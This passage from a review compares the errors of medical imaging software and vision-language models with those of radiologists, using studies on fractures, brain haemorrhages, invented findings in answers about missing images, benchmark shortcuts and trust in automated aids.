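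Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on pictures of everyday objects. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Error consistency was even higher between networks than between people. It was close to 0 between people and networks for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The pictures were deliberately strange and the networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current medical software.

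Few medical studies report anything similar. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require researchers to report how often software and clinicians fail on the same cases. Some studies publish enough detail to calculate this.

### A mock examination for software and radiologists

The mock radiology examination described earlier is one of these. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave the same 300 X-rays, about half of them normal, to a commercial program and to 26 radiologists who had passed the real examination in the past year. The X-rays formed ten papers of 30. The radiologists had 35 minutes for each paper and no information about the patients, and they needed 27 correct answers to pass it.

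The program was Smarturgences, from the French company Milvue. Its developers had trained it on more than 600,000 X-rays to find seven kinds of abnormality in the chest, bones and joints. It is not certified for the skull, spine, teeth or abdomen, and it returned no result for 41 of the X-rays. Shelmerdine and colleagues therefore marked it in several ways, first leaving those images out and later counting them as wrong, as an examiner would count a blank answer.

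| | Program | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the 41 images | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with blanks marked wrong | 68.7% | 85.2% |
| Sensitivity without the 41 images | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| Specificity without the 41 images | 75.2% | 87.3% |

When the 41 images were left out, the program passed two of the ten papers. It came first on one of them, but second to last overall. The average radiologist passed four. When those images were counted as wrong answers, the program passed none. The program and the radiologists had almost the same sensitivity, so the gap in accuracy comes mainly from false alarms on normal X-rays.

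Shelmerdine and colleagues also sorted the X-rays by how many radiologists had read them correctly. They published the program's results for only the easiest and hardest groups, so the middle row below comes from subtracting those results from the totals.

| Radiologists who were right | X-rays | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 148 | 14 (9%) |
| Between 50% and 90% | 91 | 29 (32%) |
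| Fewer than 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) |

The program's error rate rose steeply as the X-rays got harder for the radiologists. If its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, it would have been wrong about 20% of the time in every row. The radiologists' scores, not the program's, determined the rows, so the rise is good evidence that some X-rays are hard for both.

The 14 errors on easy X-rays come closest to mistakes that no human would make. Ten were false alarms, including four for lung disease, one for a dislocated shoulder and one for a broken kneecap. In the other four, the program missed the pelvis with Paget's disease, a pelvic fracture and two broken bones in the foot. All 26 radiologists were right on five of the 14 X-rays. One of these five was a normal X-ray of a child's shoulder, where the program marked a fracture near the top of the upper arm bone.

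The program was also right on half of the 20 hardest X-rays. No radiologist found the fracture on one X-ray of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, but the program marked it and rated the finding as certain. On another hard X-ray, the program and every radiologist missed a damaged joint surface in an ankle.

The program's strangest error was to report a collapsed right lung on a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen, which it should have declined to read. The diagnosis is less absurd than it sounds, because an abdominal X-ray often includes the bottom of the lungs. The program also labelled the finding as uncertain. Five of the 26 radiologists got this X-ray wrong too, but Shelmerdine and colleagues do not say what the five reported, so it is unclear whether any made the same mistake.

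### Growth plates taken for fractures

Growth plates, the layers of cartilage near the ends of children's bones, may explain the false alarm on the child's shoulder. They look like dark lines on an X-ray because cartilage absorbs much less radiation than bone. A fracture can also look like a dark line, so both doctors and software confuse the two.

In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built for fractures at the top of the thigh bone in children under eight. They tested it on 82 X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Five doctors, none of them specialists in children's bones, read the same X-rays, first without the software and then, at least four weeks later, with its marks on the screen.

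| | Fractures found, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 21 | 5 |
| Senior radiologists | 22 and 23 | 8 and 5 |
| Junior radiologist | 19 | 14 |
| Emergency doctors | 18 and 17 | 13 and 15 |

In the published examples, the software marked normal growth plates as fractures, in some cases with a confidence above 0.73. The junior radiologist and one of the emergency doctors also mistook normal features of a growing hip for fractures. Huo and colleagues say the software is more prone to this mistake and the doctors are more prone to missing fractures. Their counts don't support the first claim, because the software raised no more false alarms than the best radiologist and about a third as many as the less experienced doctors.

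Marking a growth plate is therefore a poor example of a mistake that no human would make. A specialist in children's bones might reject the mark at a glance, but the emergency doctor who sees the child first might not.

The software and the doctors probably erred on different X-rays, though. When the three less experienced doctors could see the software's marks, their combined false alarms fell from 42 to 28. That would be hard to explain if the software had usually marked the same growth plates as the doctors. Some of the improvement could have come from having seen the X-rays before, since all the doctors did the two sessions in the same order.

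### Missed brain haemorrhages

Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, examined 3,409 head CT scans from 67 Moscow hospitals. Three commercial AI programs had each processed a share of the scans. Two experts judged that 1,101 of the scans showed bleeding in the brain. The programs missed 45 of these cases and the hospitals' radiologists missed 12, but no case was missed by both.

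The researchers call this "complete complementarity" and take it as a sign that software and radiologists go wrong in different ways, but there are too few misses to establish that. If the two sets of misses were independent, they would share about 0.5 misses on average (12 × 45 / 1,101), and the most likely number would be zero.

The types of bleeding that the software and the radiologists missed also overlapped. Three-quarters of the software's misses involved subarachnoid haemorrhage, a thin layer of blood over the surface of the brain, which was the most common type among the radiologists' misses too. Three-quarters of the bleeds the radiologists missed were small.

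The overlap is harder to interpret because the radiologists could see the software's results while they wrote their reports. The software had flagged the haemorrhage in the 12 cases they missed. The two experts could also see the software's results and the radiologists' reports, which may have made them less likely to notice a haemorrhage that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

The team has published two estimates of the sensitivity that software and radiologists could achieve together. One, from a conference abstract quoted by Carey in *Study reinforces radiologist role in ICH diagnosis*, is a theoretical 99.5%, which the team warned that overlapping errors would limit in practice. The other, from the journal article, is 99.7% to 100%, allowing for up to three shared misses. Both assume that somebody acts on every correct alert. A hospital that treated every alert as a haemorrhage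 would have had 297 false positives in this sample, compared with four from the radiologists.

A newer Swedish study is a cleaner test because the hospital did not use any of the software at the time. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three programs on 3,902 head CT scans that two radiologists had already read. The first was usually a trainee, and the second was a qualified radiologist who checked the scan within a few days. The researchers confirmed 176 haemorrhages. The best program came from Aidoc, and the makers of the other two asked to remain anonymous.

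The published counts are enough to calculate error consistency on the scans with haemorrhages:

| | Missed by radiologist | Missed by software | Shared misses expected by chance | Actual shared misses | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 12 | 45 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Sweden, first reader and Aidoc | 24 | 17 | 2.3 | 7 | 0.26 |
| Sweden, first reader and program B | 24 | 64 | 8.7 | 21 | 0.35 |

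In Sweden, the software and the first reader shared two to three times as many misses as expected by chance. The true overlap may be even larger, because Järlevi and colleagues counted a scan as clear if both radiologists and all three programs had reported no bleeding. Their figures therefore exclude any haemorrhage that all of them missed.

Aidoc's program still found 17 of the 24 haemorrhages that the first reader missed, and six of the eight that both radiologists missed. Software can therefore catch many of radiologists' mistakes even when it shares more misses with them than chance would predict. Program B, however, found only three of the first reader's 24.

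The programs' false alarms look less human than their misses. Järlevi and colleagues looked for the causes of 247 false marks. Of these, 99 were on the falx, a sheet of membrane between the two halves of the brain, or on the large veins beside it. One program made 85 of those marks. Radiologists see the falx on every head scan. Another 17 marks, all from program B, had no visible cause. Järlevi and colleagues write that radiologists could easily dismiss many of the false alarms. They do not give the causes of the radiologists' false positives, 21 for the first reader and 17 for the second, so it is unclear whether any of those were also on the falx.

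### Images that are hard for everyone

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dermatologists make the same mistakes as networks. The researchers trained 25 networks to diagnose magnified pictures of skin. All 25 failed on some of the same pictures, and did so more often than expected by chance. The researchers then showed 190 of these pictures, and 80 that every network had got right, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience each.

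They used the same formula for κ, this time to measure agreement on the diagnoses themselves. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis was 0.61 on the pictures that the networks got right, but only 0.08, barely better than chance, on the pictures that the networks got wrong. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on those difficult pictures.

Poor image quality explains part of this overlap, as the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 pictures because of blur or other defects. Wrong labels could also contribute, since a network and a dermatologist who both recognise a harmless mole will seem to fail if it is labelled melanoma. The comparison exaggerates the typical overlap because Cino and colleagues chose pictures from the two extremes. But most of the failures shared by networks of several designs were evidently not nonsensical errors. *Complementary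 Vulnerabilities* cites a similar result from breast screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

### What remains of "no human would do this"

Radiologists also make mistakes that look absurd afterwards. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

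Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People concentrating on one task can fail to notice something unexpected, even when it is large and in plain view. The instructions had narrowed the radiologists' task to finding nodules. A nodule detector also does only that, and it has no output for a gorilla.

All the radiologists could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the scan again and asked about it. A person can therefore make a mistake that they would recognise as absurd a minute later. The definition of a nonsensical error allows for this, because it does not depend on the claim that no trained reader would ever make the mistake, which would be much harder to defend.

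Networks' misses mostly resemble those of radiologists. Radiologists overlook fractures, haemorrhages and gorilla pictures inserted into scans, and software tends to struggle with many of the same images. Doctors also raise many of the false alarms that happen because one thing resembles another. They mistake growth plates for fractures, and specialists have mistaken an aneurysm for part of the skull.

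It holds up best for false alarms on things that look little like the disease, such as the pacemaker in Sheffield, and for marks with no visible cause. None of these studies describes a radiologist making such a mistake. The radiologists who missed the gorilla did not report it as a nodule, so it is not a counterexample. To report a pacemaker as a nodule, a radiologist would have to look at it and misjudge it.

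Even here, the evidence is too weak to show that no human would make the error. All 26 radiologists in the mock examination read the child's shoulder correctly, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate as high as about 11% among similar radiologists. There is no such test for the pacemaker, only radiologists' judgement that they would not make the mistake. That judgement is very probably right for a rested radiologist looking directly at the marked spot.

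## Do models that read images and write text make such mistakes?

Vision-language models can make many of the same mistakes as detectors, and they sometimes also describe an image that nobody has given them. A detector cannot make this mistake because it needs an image to produce any output, while a vision-language model can answer from the question alone.

### How an image becomes text

A language model works with tokens, which are pieces of text such as short words or parts of longer ones. Before the model can use an X-ray, another network, called an image encoder, typically cuts the picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. A connecting layer then adjusts these lists so that the language model can process them alongside the user's question.

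*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes how images were prepared for Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models. The researchers resized X-rays and other flat images to 768 by 768 pixels. An encoder that used squares of 16 by 16 pixels would turn such an image into 48 × 48 = 2,304 lists of numbers. For CT scans, the researchers used the part of the model that normally handles video and treated each slice as a frame.

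To choose each token of its answer, the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the image, the question and the words it has already written:

p(answer) = p(w₁ | image, question) × p(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × …

Here w₁ and w₂ are the first and second tokens of the answer, and the vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the text that people wrote about each image. Med-Gemini's training data included 231,483 chest X-ray images with radiologists' reports from one public collection, MIMIC-CXR.

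The formula doesn't require the model to use the image. Suppose that 90 of every 100 training reports say there is no fluid around the lungs. A model that ignores the images and always gives "no fluid" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 on that phrase, compared with 0.69 if it gives a probability of 0.5. It has made more than half of the possible improvement by learning how often reports say "no fluid". To reduce the loss further, it has to use the images to identify the other ten patients, who have fluid to treat.

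The question can have a similar effect. "What type of fracture is visible?" implies that there is a fracture, and most answers to such questions in the training data probably name one. Each word of the answer also affects the next. After "there is a fracture of the", the model is likely to name a bone, whether or not one is broken.

The encoder can also lose information before the language model starts writing. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) explains that many encoders learn by matching images with their captions in small batches. If a batch contains a knee, a brain and a chest, the encoder can match each image to its caption without recording any fine detail. The language model cannot recover what the encoder left out, but it can still write a fluent report.

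### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University published *Mirage*, a study that tested what happens when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 medical and non-medical categories, and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

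The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. They distinguish mirages from more familiar hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to something the user provided. Every model tested produced mirages, in more than 60% of answers on average. Evaluators often instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence. When the researchers added such an instruction, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

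Some of the answers were medical reports. GPT-5 used the headings that radiologists use to describe a chest X-ray with clear lungs and a normal heart outline. Gemini 3 Pro found a large stroke on the left side of the brain in an MRI scan that did not exist. When the researchers asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

These errors are nonsensical, since no radiologist would report on a scan without having one. The 60% figure is less certain, partly because GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged the answers. It checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted all the rest as mirages. The figure is also an average over medical questions and questions about birds, paintings and licence plates.

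In a second experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image that was not there and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of moles. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it, and these included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. However, the prompt was misleading because it stated that one image was attached. Asking for a diagnosis may also have made the model more likely to name a disease.

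An invented normal result could be worse for a patient than an invented disease. If a patient's photograph fails to upload and they still receive a normal result, they may do nothing, whereas a patient told that they have melanoma will probably see a doctor, who can look at the mole.

Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat applications than in the interfaces that programmers use, which suggests the applications have some protection. The protection seemed to fail when a prompt mentioned an attachment.

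Hospitals normally supply the image, so these rates do not predict how often a model will invent findings in ordinary use. They matter most when an upload fails or one program drops the image while passing a request to another. Conventional software can check whether a file is attached, but it is harder to tell whether a model that has received the image is using it.

### High scores without images

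Developers usually support claims about a model's ability to read images with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The researchers also report that, for every model and benchmark, adding images raised accuracy by less than the models had already achieved without them.

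Some of the paper's other numbers don't quite support this second claim. The table below uses its results for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five possible answers each.

| Model | Without images | With images | Gain from images | With images, on 514 "clean" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 points | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 points | 39.1% |
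| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 points | 52.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro gains slightly more accuracy from images than it achieves without them, and the same is true on a microscopy benchmark. The counts may come from a different run, but either way the newest of these three models gained the most from the images.

Chance also raises the mirage score. Random guessing gets 20% of five-option questions right, and about half of yes/no questions if the answers are balanced. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-Rad, had only yes/no questions in this test. A model that scored 75% on such questions with images would have a mirage score of 67% even if it guessed at random without them. Many medical questions also include the patient's symptoms, from which a doctor could sometimes work out the answer without seeing the image.

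ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Researchers trained Qwen2.5, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On a separate, private test set, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than the radiologists on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to findings on X-rays it could not process.

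This model had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, much as a rule in the pneumonia study ranked patients well using only their hospital. For example, the right option might tend to be more specific than the wrong ones. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model can read a chest X-ray. The comparison also doesn't show that the model knows more about chest X-rays than the radiologists, who hadn't practised on 100,000 such questions.

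It is also difficult to find the questions that a model can answer without the image. Benchmark designers sometimes tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, then discard the questions it gets right. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower under this instruction than when it received the same questions without being told that the image was missing, so a designer who relies on this test will leave in some questions that should be discarded. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers differently when it behaves as if it has an image, but they have not identified the mechanism.

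The researchers propose a stricter method. They remove every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which leaves the 514 "clean" questions in the table. The three models got none of these right without images and 39% to 52% right with them. Random variation could explain some of that improvement but probably not all of it, so the models do use images, and the researchers say they are not claiming otherwise.

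The method also discards questions that the models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The method would therefore remove almost half of even a perfect benchmark. It is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how often a model ignores a patient's scan.

### One question about two images

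A benchmark can also prevent a model from succeeding through language habits alone by asking the same question about two images with different answers. Sepehri and colleagues did this in 2024, using about 80,000 published radiology images. They looked for pairs with very similar numerical representations in an encoder trained on medical images and captions, but clearly different ones in an encoder trained on images alone. GPT-4 then used each pair's captions to write a question with two possible answers, one correct for each image. A radiologist checked and revised the questions, leaving 176 pairs.

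A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both images. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right (0.5 × 0.5), or 44 of the 176. A model that gives the same answer to both images gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

| Model | Both images right, out of 176 pairs | Individual questions right | Pairs given the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 61.9% | 67% |
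| o1 | 38 | 58.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 51.1% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 56.3% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 | 50.9% | 84% |
| LLaVA-Med | 2 | 49.7% | over 95% |

Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse than random guessing on pairs, and the best result, 52, could easily be luck. The models' main problem was giving the same answer twice. LLaVA-Med, a specialised medical model, did so for almost every pair, even though its training data included these images.

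Some of the mistakes were about basic anatomy, and a radiologist would recognise many of them at a glance. The models confused the neck, chest and lower back parts of the spine, mixed up normal and displaced bones, and missed stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open.

Sepehri and colleagues deliberately chose images likely to confuse the models, so the scores are a poor guide to how the models perform on ordinary scans. The models are also old. The method is still useful, because a model cannot do well by relying on the wording of the question.

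### Difficult cases with the image supplied

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared models with four radiologists and four trainees on 50 difficult cases. Each case had one X-ray, CT or MRI image and a single correct diagnosis. Models and people alike had to give one specific diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

| Reader | Date tested | Score |
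|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | – | 83% |
| Trainees | – | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 12 August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 August 2025 | 29% |
| o3 | 4 August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 6 August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 August 2025 | 1% |

Longer reasoning barely helped. In a separate test, GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, while the average time per answer rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

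A low score here is not evidence of nonsensical errors, since the trainees also failed more than half of the test. The written reasoning is more informative. Datta and colleagues sorted its faults into six types and gave an example of each from GPT-5:

| Type of error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | A balloon-like swelling where the tube from the left kidney enters the bladder | No mention of the swelling |
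| Invented finding | Normal kidneys in the same patient | Many cysts in both kidneys, and a diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease |
| Wrong location | A parasitic cyst in the right upper chamber of the heart | A cyst in the central part of the chest, not specifically in the heart |
| Wrong interpretation | A dislocation between the collarbone and the shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, but a diagnosis of a dislocated shoulder joint |
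| Reasoning that stopped too soon | Joubert syndrome, a disorder of brain development | A different brain disorder, based only on one part of the brainstem |
| Conclusion that contradicts the findings | An abnormal chest X-ray | Signs of overinflated lungs, followed by a conclusion that the X-ray was normal |

Radiologists also miss findings and stop searching too soon, but the invented cysts and the contradictory conclusion come closer to nonsensical errors. Datta and colleagues do not say how often each type occurred. They also describe patterns that resemble human biases, such as returning to a first impression after noting evidence against it. The prompt's wording may have caused some errors. In one case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

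### When the patient's story is wrong

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) tested seven newer systems: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0. They used 32 real cases, mostly from orthopaedics, and chose each because it had a feature they expected to mislead a model. All but one included an image. They tested the publicly available versions at the highest reasoning settings, but do not give the test dates.

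An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and 19 other doctors reviewed the grades. Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst passed five, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The failures appear to include four Perplexity runs that stopped because of technical faults.

The researchers sorted the problems they saw into 18 failure modes in five families:

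| Family | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reading the image (5) | Describing an injury that the image doesn't show; leaving out decisive findings; missing or inventing implants; missing fine fractures; stopping after the first injury |
| Diagnosis and treatment (6) | Wrong diagnosis; wrong diagnosis and treatment together; wrong treatment after a correct or partly correct diagnosis; no specific operation or implant named; the same treatment for two sides with different severity; poor judgement about when to operate |
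| Using the patient's history (2) | Not noticing that the history conflicts with the image; not connecting the circumstances with the symptoms |
| Consistency (4) | Different answers on different dates; conflicting answers from different systems; uneven quality, even among correct answers; uneven depth of explanation |
| Question format (1) | Passing a case as multiple choice but failing it as an open question, or the reverse |

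Many of these errors are not nonsensical, because a surgeon could disagree with a treatment plan without finding it absurd. The errors in reading images come closer to nonsense. In one case, systems described a fracture and an operation to fix it that had never happened, and missed the metal that was in the patient. In another, a 73-year-old woman had fallen three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the artificial joint, but from the same X-ray, some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone.

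In one case, the researchers paired an X-ray with a false history that conflicted with it. To pass, a system had to report what the image showed. Three of the seven systems failed, either by interpreting the X-ray to fit the history or by giving up on analysing it independently. Yet all seven chose the correct multiple-choice option, so a benchmark that checked only the final answer would have missed the three failures. The researchers have not published this case, so other radiologists cannot judge how obvious the conflict was.

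A patient's history can also improve a model's answer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of a competing radiology model, describes a chest X-ray with many tumours that had spread to both lungs. Given only the image, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 all mistook the tumours for pneumonia or COVID-19. Given the patient's history as well, Gemini and Claude identified the tumours, while GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. Radiologists use history in the same way, but a model may improve its answer from the text alone, without finding anything more in the image.

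The same report includes an X-ray of a broken scaphoid, a small wrist bone that was also difficult to read in the mock examination. GPT-5.4 described a soft-tissue mass and intact bones, a Gemini model described a tumour beside a tendon, and Claude Opus 4.7 reported a fracture of a different bone. The makers had a commercial reason to choose examples where their own model did better, so these cases illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are.

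The wording of a request can change a model's answer. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, tested Google's MedGemma on an X-ray that showed a rib problem. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the model identified the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex. When she asked only what it could see in the X-ray, it described the chest as normal.

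The seven systems in the orthopaedic study also tended to fail on the same cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of passes and failures, compared with the 66.8% expected by chance, which gives an average error consistency of (0.744 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.23. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second system provides little protection. That is probably true of the study's hardest cases, since all seven systems failed 11 of the 32. But the study had no comparison group of doctors, so it can't show which of these cases doctors would also have failed. The pass rate it reports is not an estimate of everyday performance. The researchers may also sell evaluations based on their unpublished cases.

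### Findings invented in written reports

A model that writes a full report can invent findings even without a leading question. *RadMatch* (September 2026) compared ten models' reports with radiologists' reports, finding by finding. It also scored a fixed template that gives every patient the same text.

On a collection of 590 mostly normal chest X-ray studies, the template averaged only 0.38 errors per report, and no model did significantly better. A report made entirely of habitual phrases can therefore score well when most patients are healthy. MedGemma 27B came last on this collection and on a larger one, partly because its reports contained hedging and unsupported findings.

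Longer reports can contain both more true findings and more false ones. One of the models, RGRG, writes a sentence about each region of the chest. On the larger collection, it found the fourth-highest share of the real findings but made the third-most unsupported claims. A developer who measured only the share of real findings would have missed the unsupported claims.

### The "basilar ganglia"

The best-known invention in a written report is a brain structure called the "basilar ganglia", which does not exist. In 2024, Google published a paper and a blog post with an example of a head CT report by Med-Gemini, which mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. The invented name combines the basal ganglia, which are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies blood to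 the brainstem.

Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. According to The Verge, the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without saying so, and its employees told Moore it was a typo. After he criticised the edit publicly, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its story in August 2025.

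Corrado and Barral (2024) explain in a caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and that the report's meaning is unchanged. They also point out that the model found an abnormality that the original radiologist's report had missed.

This explanation is plausible because radiologists often dictate their reports, and a person or a speech program could easily confuse the two words. A model trained to predict the text of reports would learn the mistake. Google could support the explanation by publishing how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the training reports, but the caption includes no count.

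Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo. Tangermann suggests in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that the model blended the basal ganglia with the basilar artery. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the health system Providence, stressed the possible harm. Doctors treat problems in the two places differently, so a reader who guessed the wrong meaning could make the wrong decision.

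The explanations are compatible, because the people or programs that transcribed the reports could have made the same blend before the model learned it. Calling the mistake a "typo" is still misleading, since that suggests a one-off slip. If the model learned the phrase from its training data, it could repeat the mistake for any patient with damage in that area. The underlying finding seems to have been right in this example, which makes the mistake less serious than the invented kidney cysts.

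The phrase meets the definition of a nonsensical error because it names an anatomical structure that does not exist. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them corrected the phrase. A wrong word in an otherwise normal sentence is evidently harder to notice than a marker on a pacemaker.

### A wrong spot and a convincing reason

When a detector wrongly marks a pacemaker, the reader can see where the mark is, though not why the detector put it there. A vision-language model might instead report a nodule in the upper left lung, describe its smooth edge and recommend a CT scan. The reader then has to work out which bright spot the text refers to, or whether it refers to anything in the image.

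The model produces the description in the same way as the diagnosis, so one is not independent support for the other. Asadi and colleagues found that explanations written without an image looked like those written with one. A detailed account of a nodule's edge is therefore not evidence that the model detected an edge. Heat maps have a similar weakness, as discussed earlier, but they at least refer to actual pixels.

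A detector can only choose from a short list of outputs, but a vision-language model has words for both nodules and pacemakers. It can also write that an image is unsuitable or missing, though not always correctly. In the orthopaedic study, DeepSeek Vision wrote that a CT scan had not been uploaded, although the researchers had supplied it.

The larger vocabulary also allows a wider range of errors. Software that chooses from a fixed list of body parts can pick the wrong one but cannot invent one. A detector usually gives the same result each time it processes the same image, so a hospital can learn where it tends to go wrong. This is harder with a text model because, as Gichoya's test shows, its errors can depend on how a doctor phrases the question.

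Written reasoning can make some errors easier to catch. When GPT-5 listed signs of overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal, a careful reader could spot the contradiction without seeing the image. To catch an explanation that is consistent but wrong, the reader can ask the model the same question with another patient's image, or with no image. If the model first reported a nodule and then describes the same one again, the description did not come from the scan.

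## How do absurd errors change what readers trust and decide?

A radiologist who rejects a program's mark on a pacemaker keeps that mark from harming the patient. But seeing the error may change how the radiologist treats the program's next alert, which could be correct. A plausible false alarm, such as a mark on a sharp bend in an artery, is less likely to damage trust in the program, but readers are more likely to accept it.

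### Losing trust after an easy mistake

Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that a radiologist who sees "a silly false positive" thinks "Well, of course the AI is not smart" and could then dismiss it. This is her opinion, but psychologists have tested the idea in other settings.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people searched for a target with the help of an automated aid. Some people saw the aid make mistakes on easy trials, while others saw it make mistakes only on difficult ones. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they had the most to gain from help. They also reported targets more readily and performed worse overall. The second experiment tested both misses and false alarms, which had similar effects. Chavaillaz,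 Schwaninger and colleagues (2020), in *Some cues are more equal than others*, add that people who had seen easy misses relied on their own judgement even in complex situations where the aid was right.

People can also lose trust after mistakes that are not absurd. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well past applicants had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

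Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers. Others saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, a third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on their own next ten predictions or on the model's. Each prediction within five points of the right answer earned a dollar. After the ten predictions, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

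| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own predictions | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's predictions | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Those who had seen the model perform were also less likely to bet on it. This was a costly choice because the model was more accurate. In the group that saw both kinds of mistakes, the model's predictions were off by an average of 23 points and the participants' by 27.

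The same thing happened when people had to choose between the model and another person, so pride in their own predictions can't fully explain it. It also happened in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

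Dietvorst and colleagues tested students and online volunteers, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The model's mistakes were ordinary prediction errors that a person might also make. The experiments show that people can judge software harshly for any mistake they see, but not that they judge absurd mistakes more harshly.

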